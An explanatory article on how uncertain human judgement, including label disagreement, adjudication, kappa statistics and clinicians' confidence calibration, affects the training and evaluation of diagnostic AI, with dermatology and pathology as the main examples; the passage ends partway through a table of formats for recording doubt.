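# Uncertain human judgement in AI-assisted medical diagnosis

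## Where does human judgement enter diagnostic AI, and why does its uncertainty matter?

Diagnostic AI is software that takes in a medical image, a patient's history or both, and returns a diagnosis, a ranked list of possible diagnoses, or a recommendation such as "refer to a specialist". Developers build most of these systems by supervised learning. They collect thousands of past cases, attach an answer to each, and adjust a model until its outputs match the answers. Then they test the model on cases they had held back, counting how many of its outputs match. In many specialties, clinicians provide the answers. Clinicians also decide whether to act on the model's output.

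An annotator supplies the answer for a case, which is called a label. Developers score a diagnosis against a label called the reference standard. Much of the machine-learning literature calls it "ground truth", a term that can suggest too much certainty. A label may record what a pathologist saw in a tissue sample, or what two out of three dermatologists concluded from a phone photograph.

### From label to decision

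Human judgement enters diagnostic AI at four points: the training label, the test label, the findings someone enters during use, and the final decision. AI diagnosis of skin disease involves all four. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes a system built at Google that ranks 26 common skin conditions using photographs and 45 items of history and demographic information. Its cases came from a teledermatology (remote diagnosis) service. For training, between 1 and 29 dermatologists reviewed each of 14,021 cases. Pathologists never confirm most skin conditions, so the dermatologists' differential diagnoses (ranked lists of possible conditions) had to serve as the correct answer.

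To test the system, three board-certified dermatologists reviewed each of 3,756 later cases. The system's first choice was counted as correct if it matched the panel, which it did in 71% of cases. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) returned to the same classification task in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* and found that this kind of scoring severely overestimates performance because it treats the panel's top answer as certain.

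When the system is in use, someone has to enter the patient's history. The items that most affected accuracy were the type of problem as the patient reported it ("rash", "hair loss"), a history of psoriasis, and how long the complaint had lasted. Other designs need more from the clinician. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) study models that first predict intermediate findings, called concepts, and then compute the diagnosis from them. A radiologist who notices that the model has missed a lung lesion can switch "lung lesion" to present, a correction called a concept intervention, and the model then recomputes its prediction. Collins and colleagues point out that earlier work on such models mostly assumes that the person making the correction is always certain and right.

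Google's study stopped at testing, so we need a system that hospitals have used to show how the final decision is made. DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, assesses close-up images of single lesions for signs of cancer. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023), which has co-authors from the company, reports on its use at two English hospitals between July 2021 and October 2022. After a general practitioner refers the patient, a photographer or healthcare assistant takes the images and judges whether DERM may assess the lesion (hair, ulceration or a width above 15 mm rules it out). If DERM recommends discharge, a consultant dermatologist reviews the case within 48 hours and can overturn the recommendation. Everyone else goes to a hospital dermatologist, who discharges the patient or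 arranges a biopsy, surgery or follow-up.

Those last decisions are then used as test labels. The final diagnosis of a malignant lesion rested on histology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, but a dermatologist's clinical opinion was enough for a benign lesion if no tissue existed. If DERM and the dermatologist both misclassified a cancer as a harmless mole, it would therefore count as a success for DERM in the lesion statistics. As a partial safeguard, if a patient came back within six months and histology then found cancer, this counted as a miss for the service as a whole.

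### Doubt, disagreement and error

Someone may be unsure at each of these points. Stutz and colleagues separate two sources of doubt about a label. Inherent uncertainty remains because the available image or record does not settle the diagnosis. Annotation uncertainty comes from problems in the labelling process, such as slips, inexperience, unclear instructions, an awkward labelling tool or too few annotators. Spending on more annotators or better training can reduce annotation uncertainty. But if the photograph leaves a case open, extra readers will not settle it, though a biopsy might.

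Both of these differ from error, disagreement and stated doubt. Error is a mismatch between the label and the patient, disagreement is a fact about a group of people, and stated doubt is one person's report of their own confidence. Some short cases show the differences.

If five dermatologists all call a lesion a naevus (an ordinary mole) and tissue later shows a melanoma, their label was wrong even though they agreed and perhaps stated no doubt. Something close to this happens with real experts. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five neural-network architectures on a public collection of skin images, picked out images that all five got wrong, and showed 190 of them to six dermatologists, each with more than twenty years' experience. The majority called 18 of 58 melanomas a naevus. Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation, because histology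 had confirmed 245 of the 254 hard images whose label source the researchers could trace. Since the images were chosen for being hard, the figure can't be used to estimate error rates in a clinic, but it does show that a majority of very experienced dermatologists can settle on the wrong answer. *Framing diagnostic error* observes that agreement among several clinicians can itself obscure a mistake, which makes such errors hard to see outside the laboratory.

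Suppose two dermatologists see a photograph of a red, scaly patch that could be either eczema or psoriasis, and each gives a different diagnosis. At least one label is wrong about the patient, even though neither dermatologist misread the photograph.

A label can also be wrong when the image is clear and the annotator has no doubt, for example if the annotator recognises a lesion as benign but clicks the next entry in the menu. Public test sets contain wrong labels. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) had several dermatologists check six widely used skin-image sets, estimated the share of label errors in each, and removed near-duplicates and irrelevant pictures that earlier curation had missed.

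Three dermatologists can all diagnose melanoma while each is only 55% sure. Their labels capture that doubt only if the labelling form has a field for it. SCIN, a public collection of skin photographs that patients took themselves, records each dermatologist's confidence in their diagnoses. It also records an earlier judgement, whether the pictures are good enough to diagnose from. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) reports that all three reviewing dermatologists found the images gradable in 318 of 716 cases.

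Real labelling rounds mix all this. In Google's test, clinicians scored badly on allergic contact dermatitis, a rash caused by contact with an allergen, and two other dermatologists reviewed the 27 cases. Eight lacked the classic appearance, so the doubt about them was largely inherent. But some clinicians were marked wrong for writing "contact dermatitis", a broader term that also covers irritation without allergy. For the dark marks that inflammation leaves behind, clinicians often named the disease that had caused the marks, so they were answering a slightly different question from the one the scorers had in mind.

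This is why we can't infer the kind of uncertainty from the amount of disagreement. Small panels make the problem worse because they can miss disagreement entirely. Suppose three in ten dermatologists would call a certain lesion malignant. If three are chosen at random, all of them will call it benign about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), and the dataset will show perfect agreement on a case that dermatologists disagree about. Stutz and colleagues contrast such panels with a dataset of everyday pictures that has fifty annotators per image. With that many, persistent disagreement probably does mean that the picture is ambiguous.

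### When a small probability is enough to act

Whether it matters that a label has lost the doubt behind it depends on what a doctor would have done with the doubt. Medical decision theory has a rule for this, which the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published in 1975. Suppose a clinician must either act (cut out a lesion, say) or leave things alone, with no further test available. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease, *B* the benefit of acting when the disease is there, and *C* the harm of acting when it is not. Compared with doing nothing, acting gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. It is worth doing when

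*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*).

If, for illustration, *C* = 1 and *B* = 19, the benefit of removing a melanoma is nineteen times the harm of a needless excision. The threshold is then 0.05, so a clinician who accepts those weights should operate on any lesion with more than a 5% chance of being malignant.

Suppose ten experts examine a lesion and three call it malignant. Majority vote stores the hard label "benign", a single answer with no record of doubt. If the probability of malignancy were 0.3, it would be six times the threshold for excision. Excising a hundred such lesions would then bring 30 × 19 = 570 units of benefit and 70 units of harm, but the stored label points towards leaving them all alone. A soft label would preserve the experts' split by recording 0.3 malignant and 0.7 benign.

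But a share of votes measures how many experts think malignancy is the most likely diagnosis, not how often such lesions turn out to be cancer. If ten experts each put the chance of melanoma at 0.4, all ten vote "benign" and the share of malignant votes is zero, even though each believes the probability is eight times the threshold. Cino and colleagues noticed that their dermatologists instead tended towards malignant diagnoses, and thought this reasonable given how dangerous a missed melanoma is. Votes cast for that reason already reflect some of the harm that the formula is meant to weigh, so using their share as *p* counts that harm twice. To turn a vote share of three in ten into a probability, researchers would have to obtain tissue from many lesions with that share and count the cancers.

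I think most of the example still holds despite the objection, because leaving the lesion alone is right only if the true probability is less than a sixth of the vote share. That could be the case, but nobody can check it from a dataset that labels a lesion "benign" whether it received three votes out of ten or none.

Doctors already act on low probabilities of cancer. According to *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*, 6.5% of more than 500,000 urgent skin referrals to British hospitals in 2019/20 led to a diagnosis of skin cancer. This is an average, so the least suspicious lesions that doctors referred must have carried a lower risk. Liu and colleagues likewise note that melanoma anywhere on a differential diagnosis may prompt a biopsy, even when it is not the most likely diagnosis. DERM similarly outputs the most dangerous diagnosis whose threshold the lesion crosses,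 so a lesion that is probably a harmless keratosis is labelled "melanoma" if its melanoma score is high enough. Its developers set the thresholds to reach sensitivity targets (at least 95% for melanoma), which take the place of *C* and *B*.

### How much harm diagnostic error does

The most prominent national estimate comes from Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*. They estimate that 795,000 Americans die or are permanently disabled each year after a missed or delayed diagnosis, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. For each of fifteen dangerous diseases, they multiplied the number of cases a year by the rate of serious harm from misdiagnosis. For stroke, 952,000 cases and a rate of 9.8% give about 94,000 people harmed. They then added estimates for the remaining vascular events, infections and cancers, and scaled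 the sum up to cover all other diseases. Melanoma accounts for only about 4,000 of the total, although clinicians miss or delay the diagnosis in an estimated 13.6% of cases.

Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) examined the data behind the harm rates in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, an editorial in the same journal. Every rate depends on the figure that 30.8% of diagnostic errors end in death or permanent disability, which comes from pooling 374 harmed patients from five studies. Two were surveys that asked physicians to recall an error, and people tend to recall the bad ones. Two used record reviews that select patients likely to have been harmed. The fifth relied on voluntary incident reports and probably gave too low a figure. The editorialists also doubted that a missed secondary diagnosis does as much damage as a missed primary one. They preferred Newman-Toker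 and colleagues' estimate for primary diagnoses alone, which is 549,000, and would say that errors "contributed to" the harm rather than caused it.

The review of emergency departments that supplied some of the error rates is also disputed. ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* quotes an expert panelist who saw "a fatal flaw" in the review's national extrapolation and wanted it removed. A safer estimate is that diagnostic error contributes to serious harm in about half a million patients a year. Even that covers only one side of the treatment threshold, because Newman-Toker and colleagues left out needless tests and treatment.

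### Why one hidden doubt reaches many patients

Clinicians make these errors one at a time. If three in ten dermatologists would call a certain kind of lesion malignant, a patient with such a lesion who sees a dermatologist at random has a 30% chance of that diagnosis, and may get another chance with a second opinion. But if a model is trained on the majority label and fits it well, it will classify every such lesion as benign. Variation between doctors is a nuisance in most respects, but some of these patients had been getting biopsies because of it.

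In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, an essay about bone-marrow cells, Gitau (2026) argues that a model that learns from one annotator learns that annotator's version of the diagnostic standard, and that majority voting discards the information that a case was borderline. The usual test will not reveal this loss if the same procedure produced the test labels. Borderline lesions in the test set are then also labelled "benign", and the model is marked correct each time it predicts that label.

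There is good evidence that models repeat their mistakes, but less evidence that bad labels are the cause. In the image collection that Cino and colleagues used, all five architectures misclassified the same 823 images. If each network's errors had been random, the expected number would have been between 0 and 3. Their test rules out chance but doesn't identify the cause. Possible causes include poor images, shared training data and similar architectures. Bad labels probably explain little of this overlap, because histology had confirmed most of the labels they could trace. Even so, if something in the training data causes a model to misclassify one lesion, the model will probably misclassify similar lesions too, and buying a second model trained on the same data may not help.

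DERM assessed 10,925 cases at the two hospitals in about fifteen months. If one case in a hundred belonged to a group whose labels left out a real doubt, about 109 people would have received the same unwarranted answer. Because the fault is uniform, a developer can correct it for everyone at once, but only after someone finds it.

### Trust and reliability

Whether clinicians catch a repeated mistake depends partly on how much they trust the system. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the system. Reliability is how consistently the system, or a clinician and the system together, gives correct results under the conditions of use. Either can be high while the other is low. A clinician can depend on an unreliable tool because it is quick and its answers sound confident, or ignore a reliable one after a single embarrassing mistake.

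The second readers at the two hospitals at first seem to have trusted DERM too little. They overturned between 36% and 49% of its recommendations to discharge, depending on the site and the version of DERM. For the later version, in use from April 2022, this affected 734 patients, none of whom turned out to have skin cancer. Among the lesions with a final diagnosis, that version had correctly flagged all 76 confirmed melanomas.

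The readers had better grounds than this suggests, however. Hospital dermatologists later discharged only 270 of the 734. Thomas and colleagues also measured how well DERM identified all lesions that should stay in the pathway, including precancerous ones, and the later version labelled about one in eight of these as benign. DERM was highly reliable at catching melanoma but much less reliable at deciding who could go home, which was the decision the second readers were checking.

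Clinicians can also trust a tool more than the evidence justifies. Among patients with Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI, the two darkest on the six-step scale that dermatologists use for skin colour, 94 lesions had a final diagnosis. One was a basal cell carcinoma, a common and slow-growing skin cancer, and none was a melanoma. DERM referred the carcinoma correctly, but a single cancer is almost no evidence of how many it would miss. A dermatologist who relies on the tool equally for every patient may be right to do so, but the data from the two hospitals are not enough to establish that for patients with these skin types.

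## How often do expert clinicians disagree?

The dermatologists who check DERM's recommendations would also disagree with one another about some patients. How often experts disagree depends mostly on the kind of case. Nearly all pathologists recognise invasive breast cancer on a slide, but they disagree with a specialist panel about half the time when the cells are abnormal but not yet cancer. The reported rate also depends on how researchers count agreement, because the simplest count can make poor agreement look excellent.

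### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 images. Each calls 10 of them positive, and they share five of those calls.

| | Reader B: positive | Reader B: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: positive | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Reader A: negative | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 images. But two readers who picked their ten positives at random would also agree on most images. Both would say "positive" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of them and "negative" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance alone gives an agreement of 0.82. Kappa (κ) measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the readers covered:

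κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Many medical papers use a scale from the statisticians Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These labels are conventions, so a hospital can't use them to judge what is safe.

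Raw agreement is high here because positives are rare. Both readers call nearly every image negative, so they would often agree by chance. If each had called 50 images positive and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. *Towards a New Standard* has a real example, in which two pathologists made 146 paired assessments of breast tissue with a new kind of microscope. They agreed on whether the specimen was suitable for assessment 98.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.65. They agreed slightly less often on whether it contained a tumour, 97.3% of the time, yet kappa was 0.94. Presumably almost every specimen was suitable, which would make chance agreement on suitability high.

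When a finding is rare, one or two disputed images can lower kappa sharply. Some researchers therefore use a variant that fixes chance agreement at 0.50 for any yes-or-no question. For the two radiologists, this variant gives 0.80 instead of 0.44. Measuring agreement separately for positive and negative calls is more informative. The radiologists made 20 positive calls in total, and the other reader agreed with 10 of them, so positive agreement is 0.50. Negative agreement is 0.94, or 170 of 180 calls.

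Clinicians can agree much more about which findings are absent than about which are present. In *Clinicians’ Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*, Pehrson, Li and colleagues (2025) had six clinicians label 100 chest X-rays for findings outside the lungs, such as fractures and an enlarged heart. The fixed-chance kappa was 0.87, or "almost perfect", but negative agreement was 0.97 and positive agreement only 0.25. Pehrson and colleagues conclude that the labels are consistent and reliable, which is fair for absent findings. But a developer who wants a model to find fractures needs the positive labels, and the clinicians mostly disagreed about those. The 0.25 is uncertain, because the researchers had chosen the X-rays for their lung findings and some of the other labels probably had very few positive cases.

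### Two pathologists, or one pathologist twice

Histology is the reference standard for most cancers, so disagreement among pathologists affects the labels that developers trust most. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, gave 115 American pathologists 60 breast biopsies each, from a pool of 240, with one slide per biopsy. Three specialists had already agreed on a reference diagnosis for every case. The pathologists matched it in 75.3% of their readings, but the rate varied a great deal by diagnosis:

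- 96% for invasive cancer
- 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the cancer cells have not left the milk duct
- 48% for atypia, abnormal cells that raise the risk of a later cancer
- 87% for benign tissue without atypia

Of the 27 pathologists who read one of the atypia slides, nine called it benign, thirteen atypia and five DCIS. The woman might have had no treatment, or surgery and radiotherapy, depending on who read her slide.

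Moles and melanomas are even harder to classify. In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017), 187 pathologists each read 48 skin biopsies and sorted them into five classes. Each class has a suggested treatment, from no further treatment for an ordinary mole (class I) to wide excision for an invasive melanoma (classes IV and V). Two pathologists looking at the same slide chose the same class 55% of the time (kappa 0.42).

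At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read their slides again without knowing that they had seen them before. They gave the same diagnosis 67% of the time (κ = 0.57). When they had first put a mole in class II, which includes moderately abnormal moles, they put it there again 35% of the time.

Lasting differences between people can explain only part of this disagreement. Two pathologists disagreed on 45% of readings, and one pathologist disagreed with their own earlier reading on 33%. Roughly three-quarters of the disagreement would therefore have arisen even if the same person had read the slide both times. Some pathologists may have changed their standards in the months between readings, but that is unlikely to explain a third of all readings. Breast pathology shows the same pattern. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists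 who reread breast biopsies after six months agreed with themselves on 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS cases and 53% of atypia cases.

Experts can be far more consistent when the question is narrower. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a course in which 751 pathologists judged whether the share of stained cells in a lung tumour reached a cut-off. Doctors use PD-L1, a protein, to help decide who should get immunotherapy. Individual pathologists repeated their own answer in 95.9% of assessments at the 1% cut-off and 91.4% at the 50% cut-off. However, they were being trained on this task, and the second reading came on the second day of the course, when some may have remembered the first.

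### Outlining the same structure

Some systems learn to outline an organ, a nerve or a tumour, so their labels are drawn outlines. Researchers usually compare two outlines with the Dice score, which is twice the area they share divided by the sum of their areas. If two experts each mark 100 pixels and have 48 in common, the score is 0.48.

That happens to be the average for nerves in *Variability between human experts and artificial intelligence in identification of anatomical structures* (Bowness, Morse and colleagues, 2023). Nineteen British anaesthetists, all experts in using ultrasound to guide nerve-blocking injections, outlined 100 structures in scans of healthy volunteers. The mean score was 0.88 for arteries and 0.80 for muscles. For the radial nerve in the armpit it was 0.21, and the median was zero, so in about half of the comparisons the two experts had marked different places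 or one of them had marked nothing. Small structures tend to get lower Dice scores because a shift of a few pixels removes a larger share of the overlap for a thin nerve than for a thigh muscle, but this can't explain outlines that don't overlap at all.

In *When Experts Disagree*, Geshvadi, So and colleagues (2025) compared the work of two expert annotators who had traced the blood vessels in 66 brain angiograms (X-ray images taken with a contrast dye). To find out who was right where the tracings differed, the researchers circled spots in 100 small patches and asked eleven raters whether each spot was a vessel. The raters said yes 76% of the time where only the first annotator had drawn a vessel, and 84% of the time where only the second had. Apparently each annotator had missed many real vessels, so neither set of tracings could be treated as correct. But circling a spot may have made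 the raters more likely to say yes, because they also saw a vessel in more than a third of the spots that both annotators had left blank.

### Why clinicians disagree

None of these studies isolates a single cause, though some of them can rule one out or show that it matters.

The best evidence on missing information comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical chatbot answers, for which physicians judge whether an answer meets a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the items, and larger panels would have disagreed more often, since 94% of items had only two graders. For some of the questions, a separate group of physicians had recorded what made them uncertain. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of items when the question lacked context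 or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain (an odds ratio of 2.55). When the only uncertainty was that medicine has no settled answer, they disagreed on 13.4%, almost the same as with no uncertainty.

The HealthBench physicians graded a chatbot's answers and did not make diagnoses themselves, so their grades don't show that doctors agree on hard diagnoses. Two doctors who don't know what is wrong with a patient can still agree that an answer was suitably cautious. The uncertainty tags also explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the variation has some other source.

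Experts may disagree partly because they use different thresholds for a diagnosis. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) had eight expert pathologists classify the same 792 suspicious skin lesions. One diagnosed non-invasive melanoma, which has not grown below the top layer of skin, in 4.7% of the lesions, and another in 18.6%. Slips would tend to even out over so many lesions, so these two experts probably used different thresholds. In HealthBench, by contrast, physicians' general strictness hardly mattered. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and the criterion explained another 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% includes both slips and physicians' reactions to particular answers, which Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate because no physician had graded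 the same item twice.

Unclear categories also contribute to disagreement. The pathologists in the 2017 melanoma study used an average of ten different terms for each slide. Many of these terms lead to the same treatment, and sorting them into five classes removes differences that are only in vocabulary. The 55% agreement was measured after this sorting. Differences between national guidelines explain little of the disagreement, at least for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS). In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, nine pathologists from the Netherlands, Britain and the United States graded slides from 425 women as low, intermediate or high grade. Kappa was 0.50, and adjusting for the national guidelines raised it only to 0.53. Pathologists seem to disagree because they have to divide a continuous range of disease into separate grades.

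Merging neighbouring categories is one way to reduce disagreement. *Inter-observer reproducibility of classical lobular neoplasia (B3 lesions) in preoperative breast biopsies* cites a study of two closely related breast lesions in which pathologists classified 17% of one and 58% of the other correctly. They classified 74% correctly when the two counted as a single category. Merging cannot lower agreement, but it helps patients only if doctors would treat both lesions the same way.

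Skill makes less difference than one might expect. In the breast study, pathologists who read fewer than five breast cases a week matched the panel 72% of the time, compared with 80% for those who read twenty or more. *Pathologist characteristics associated with accuracy and reproducibility of melanocytic skin lesion interpretation* (2018) likewise found that pathologists with specialty training and more experience diagnosed more accurately. Both studies measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of specialists, so specialists may score higher partly because they share the panel's habits.

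The anaesthetists rarely made obvious slips. They drew a closed shape where the instructions asked for a line, or the reverse, in 26 of at most 1,710 annotations. A click on the wrong diagnosis in a menu would be harder to spot.

### What discussion can settle

Adjudication turns several conflicting opinions into one label, through discussion or a senior expert's decision. It works well when the disagreement comes from an oversight. The three specialists who set the reference diagnoses for the breast study all agreed on 180 of the 240 cases before they met. In one of the other 60, two of them had missed a tiny spot where DCIS had begun to invade the surrounding tissue, and the group confirmed it after looking at the slide together. Discussion can also reveal that two people are using a word differently, or that one of them has overlooked part of the record.

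It is less clear what happened when the specialists had all seen the same cells but judged them differently. In their meetings, they changed 25 of their own initial readings from DCIS to atypia and only two from atypia to DCIS. A second look may have shown that the lesions really were milder, or the group may have preferred the milder diagnosis when in doubt. Finding out would require following the women to see who developed cancer. Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that the panel's classifications predict outcomes better than those of the other pathologists.

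If a senior expert has the casting vote, a model trained on the final labels would also learn that one annotator's standard for the disputed cases, as Gitau warned. The German melanoma dataset, which Haggenmüller and colleagues released for AI development, is an example. At least five of the eight experts agreed on 720 of the 792 lesions. For the other 72, the researchers used the diagnosis of the most experienced pathologist, who was also the panel member who diagnosed invasive melanoma most often and non-invasive melanoma least often. Of these 72 lesions, 37 were labelled invasive melanoma, and they make up almost a fifth of all the invasive melanomas in the dataset and a third of the thinnest ones.

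### Do the studies exaggerate?

Many clinicians would object that these studies don't reflect how they work. In a hospital, they know the patient's history and can look at earlier images, order another stain or ask a colleague. Most of the studies took these aids away, and several also filled their test sets with difficult cases.

Much of the disagreement that studies find among pathologists arises because the studies include an unusually high share of difficult cases. In the 2017 melanoma study, class I lesions made up 10% of the test set, compared with about 83% of biopsies at a large American health plan. The pathologists matched the reference panel on 52% of the test readings, but estimated agreement rose to 82.8% when Elmore and colleagues reweighted the results to the health plan's mix of cases. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* summarises a review of breast studies that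 found a similar pattern. Pathologists misread 0 to 3.2% of benign lesions as DCIS in studies with consecutive, random or stratified samples, but up to 9.6% in deliberately enriched samples and up to 34.5% among cases sent for a second opinion.

But a realistic mix of cases raises the overall share of confirmed diagnoses mainly because so many of the cases are easy. The reweighting does not change the results for difficult lesions, and the panel would still confirm only 35% of diagnoses in class III, which includes melanoma that has not yet invaded.

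The objection about missing history and tests applies much less to the study of eight melanoma experts, who had clinical data for every patient and read lesions that came in consecutively from hospitals. Their kappa was 0.70, well above the 0.42 in the American study. Two of the eight, picked at random, would have agreed on about 80% of the lesions. The clinical data may have helped, but these experts were also more experienced than the American readers and chose from four categories instead of five. For non-invasive melanoma, kappa was still only 0.43, and all eight agreed on just 10 of 73 cases.

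In the same study, the panel disagreed with the pathologists who had made the diagnosis in routine care on 14.9% of lesions. The panel moved 15 lesions from invasive melanoma to ordinary mole and seven the other way. The disagreement rate was 5.7% at one hospital and between 17.5% and 19.3% at the five others with enough cases. The hospital with the lowest rate routinely stains doubtful lesions for additional markers, often examines them with a laser microscope before surgery, and requires two pathologists for every melanoma diagnosis. Its patients may also have differed, but this is the best sign in these studies that the resources of a good clinic reduce disagreement.

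Expert clinicians can disagree even when they have detailed information about the patient. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* reports that specialists at a melanoma unit, who had the clinical and dermoscopic findings (those from a magnified view of the skin), changed 68 of 121 diagnoses, although such units tend to see difficult cases. In psychiatry the clinician can question the patient directly, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of the American diagnostic manual in which kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.28 for major depression.

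The objection applies less to training labels than to clinics, because annotators usually work under conditions much like those of the studies. Google's dermatologists, for example, could not touch the skin, ask the patient another question or send a sample to the laboratory.

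## How well can clinicians say how sure they are?

An annotator who cannot touch the skin or order a test can still say how sure they are of a diagnosis. This helps a developer only if the annotator tends to be surer when right than when wrong. Most clinicians are, but often only slightly. They are usually too confident about hard cases, and different people can mean different things by "likely" or "70%".

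Clinicians are well calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* gives the example of a physician who expects 10% of their first diagnoses to be wrong, and roughly 10% are. But a dermatologist who diagnoses 70% of her patients correctly could say "70%" every time and be perfectly calibrated, without showing which of her diagnoses to check. To show that, her confidence also has to be higher for the right diagnoses than for the wrong ones, a property called resolution.

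### Confidence in easy and hard cases

In a much-cited 2013 study, Meyer and colleagues gave 118 American general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. They revealed each case in stages, from the patient's history to the test results, and at each stage the physicians listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The physicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and only 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. Hardeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in *Bold and Wrong* that certainty about the hardest cases should have been very low. The more confident physicians also requested fewer additional tests, so they were less likely to discover a mistake.

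Four cases are very few, and a hard case is by definition one that doctors tend to get wrong. A physician might be right about 64% of all the diagnoses she feels 64% sure of, and still look overconfident if researchers select the misleading cases. It is also unclear whether a physician who rates her confidence at 6.4 out of 10 means that she has a 64% chance of being right.

Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* and found a smaller gap. Nearly 70 dermatologists, residents and medical students looked at 50 photographs of widely varying difficulty, chose one of three diagnoses for each, and rated their confidence from 33% (a pure guess) to 100%. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 6.3 percentage points among the dermatologists, 5.5 among the residents and 14.8 among the students.

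Participants were weaker at resolution, the ability to give correct diagnoses higher confidence ratings than incorrect ones. When a dermatologist gave different ratings to a correct and an incorrect diagnosis, the correct one had the higher rating about two-thirds of the time (a gamma correlation of 0.35), compared with half by chance. For students, the figure was about 54%. Participants had no patient history or magnified images, which may have made it harder both to diagnose and to judge their own answers.

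Other specialties show similar results. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, physicians' median confidence was 8 out of 10 for the 60 cases they solved and also 8 for the 51 they got wrong. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, accuracy fell from 69.8% on one of the seven cases to 34.9% on another, while mean confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.3.

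Confidence was more informative in a large European study of dark spots on the face, some of them melanomas. Cartocci, Luschi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience in Facial Melanoma*, collected 2,445 assessments from 157 dermatologists and residents. The readers correctly distinguished melanoma from other lesions 78.1% of the time when they felt confident, 65.9% when uncertain and 61.4% when not confident. About 42% of the images in the collection showed melanoma, so a reader who always answered "not melanoma" would have scored 58% on the same mix. A developer could therefore treat the "not confident" answers as little better than no reading. However, the link between confidence and accuracy largely disappeared when the researchers also split the assessments by experience and perceived difficulty.

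Asking clinicians once to rate their own skill takes less time than asking how sure they are about every case, but the evidence that these ratings predict accuracy is mixed. Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, had 481 German health professionals judge whether the skin around chronic wounds was waterlogged. Those with high confidence in their own skill were right 84.2% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the rest, though every image was clear-cut. Among the trainee doctors in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, average confidence explained only 3% of the variation in average accuracy. A general rating that predicts accuracy can help a developer choose annotators, but it can't identify the doubtful cases.

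### What radiologists mean by "likely"

Outside experiments, clinicians usually express doubt in words. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) tested these words using 2,662 pairs of reports from a Boston hospital. Each pair described a chest X-ray and a CT scan that a patient had within 12 hours of each other. CT shows the chest in three dimensions, so the researchers used the CT report as the reference standard for the X-ray report. They surveyed 142 radiologists to establish what each phrase meant. Because people differ over what "likely" means, they represented it as a spread of probabilities rather than a single number.

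Radiologists were underconfident when they wrote phrases such as "possibly", meaning the finding turned up on CT more often than the phrase implies. They were overconfident when they wrote "likely". They also tended to be overconfident about infection and underconfident about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Individual radiologists favoured different phrases, with one preferring "may" and another "likely".

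These results may not apply to most chest X-rays. Few patients have a CT scan within hours of an X-ray, and those who do probably have unusually puzzling or serious conditions. The CT reports also contained hedged phrases, and the radiologists who wrote them may have read the X-ray report first. A language model extracted the phrases, with some errors. A radiologist who always writes "likely" for a 60% chance would count as overconfident if most colleagues use the word for 80%, even if her own estimate is accurate, though the effect on the doctor who reads her report is the same as if she were overconfident.

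### Five ways to record doubt

Bhise, Rajan and colleagues (2017) describe the measurement of diagnostic uncertainty as poorly understood in *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine*. Developers have no standard format to copy, but they can choose among at least five.

| Format | What it captures | Cost in time | How it distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cannot tell" option | The image does not settle the diagnosis | One click | Hides which way the clinician leans; annotators can use it to skip hard cases |
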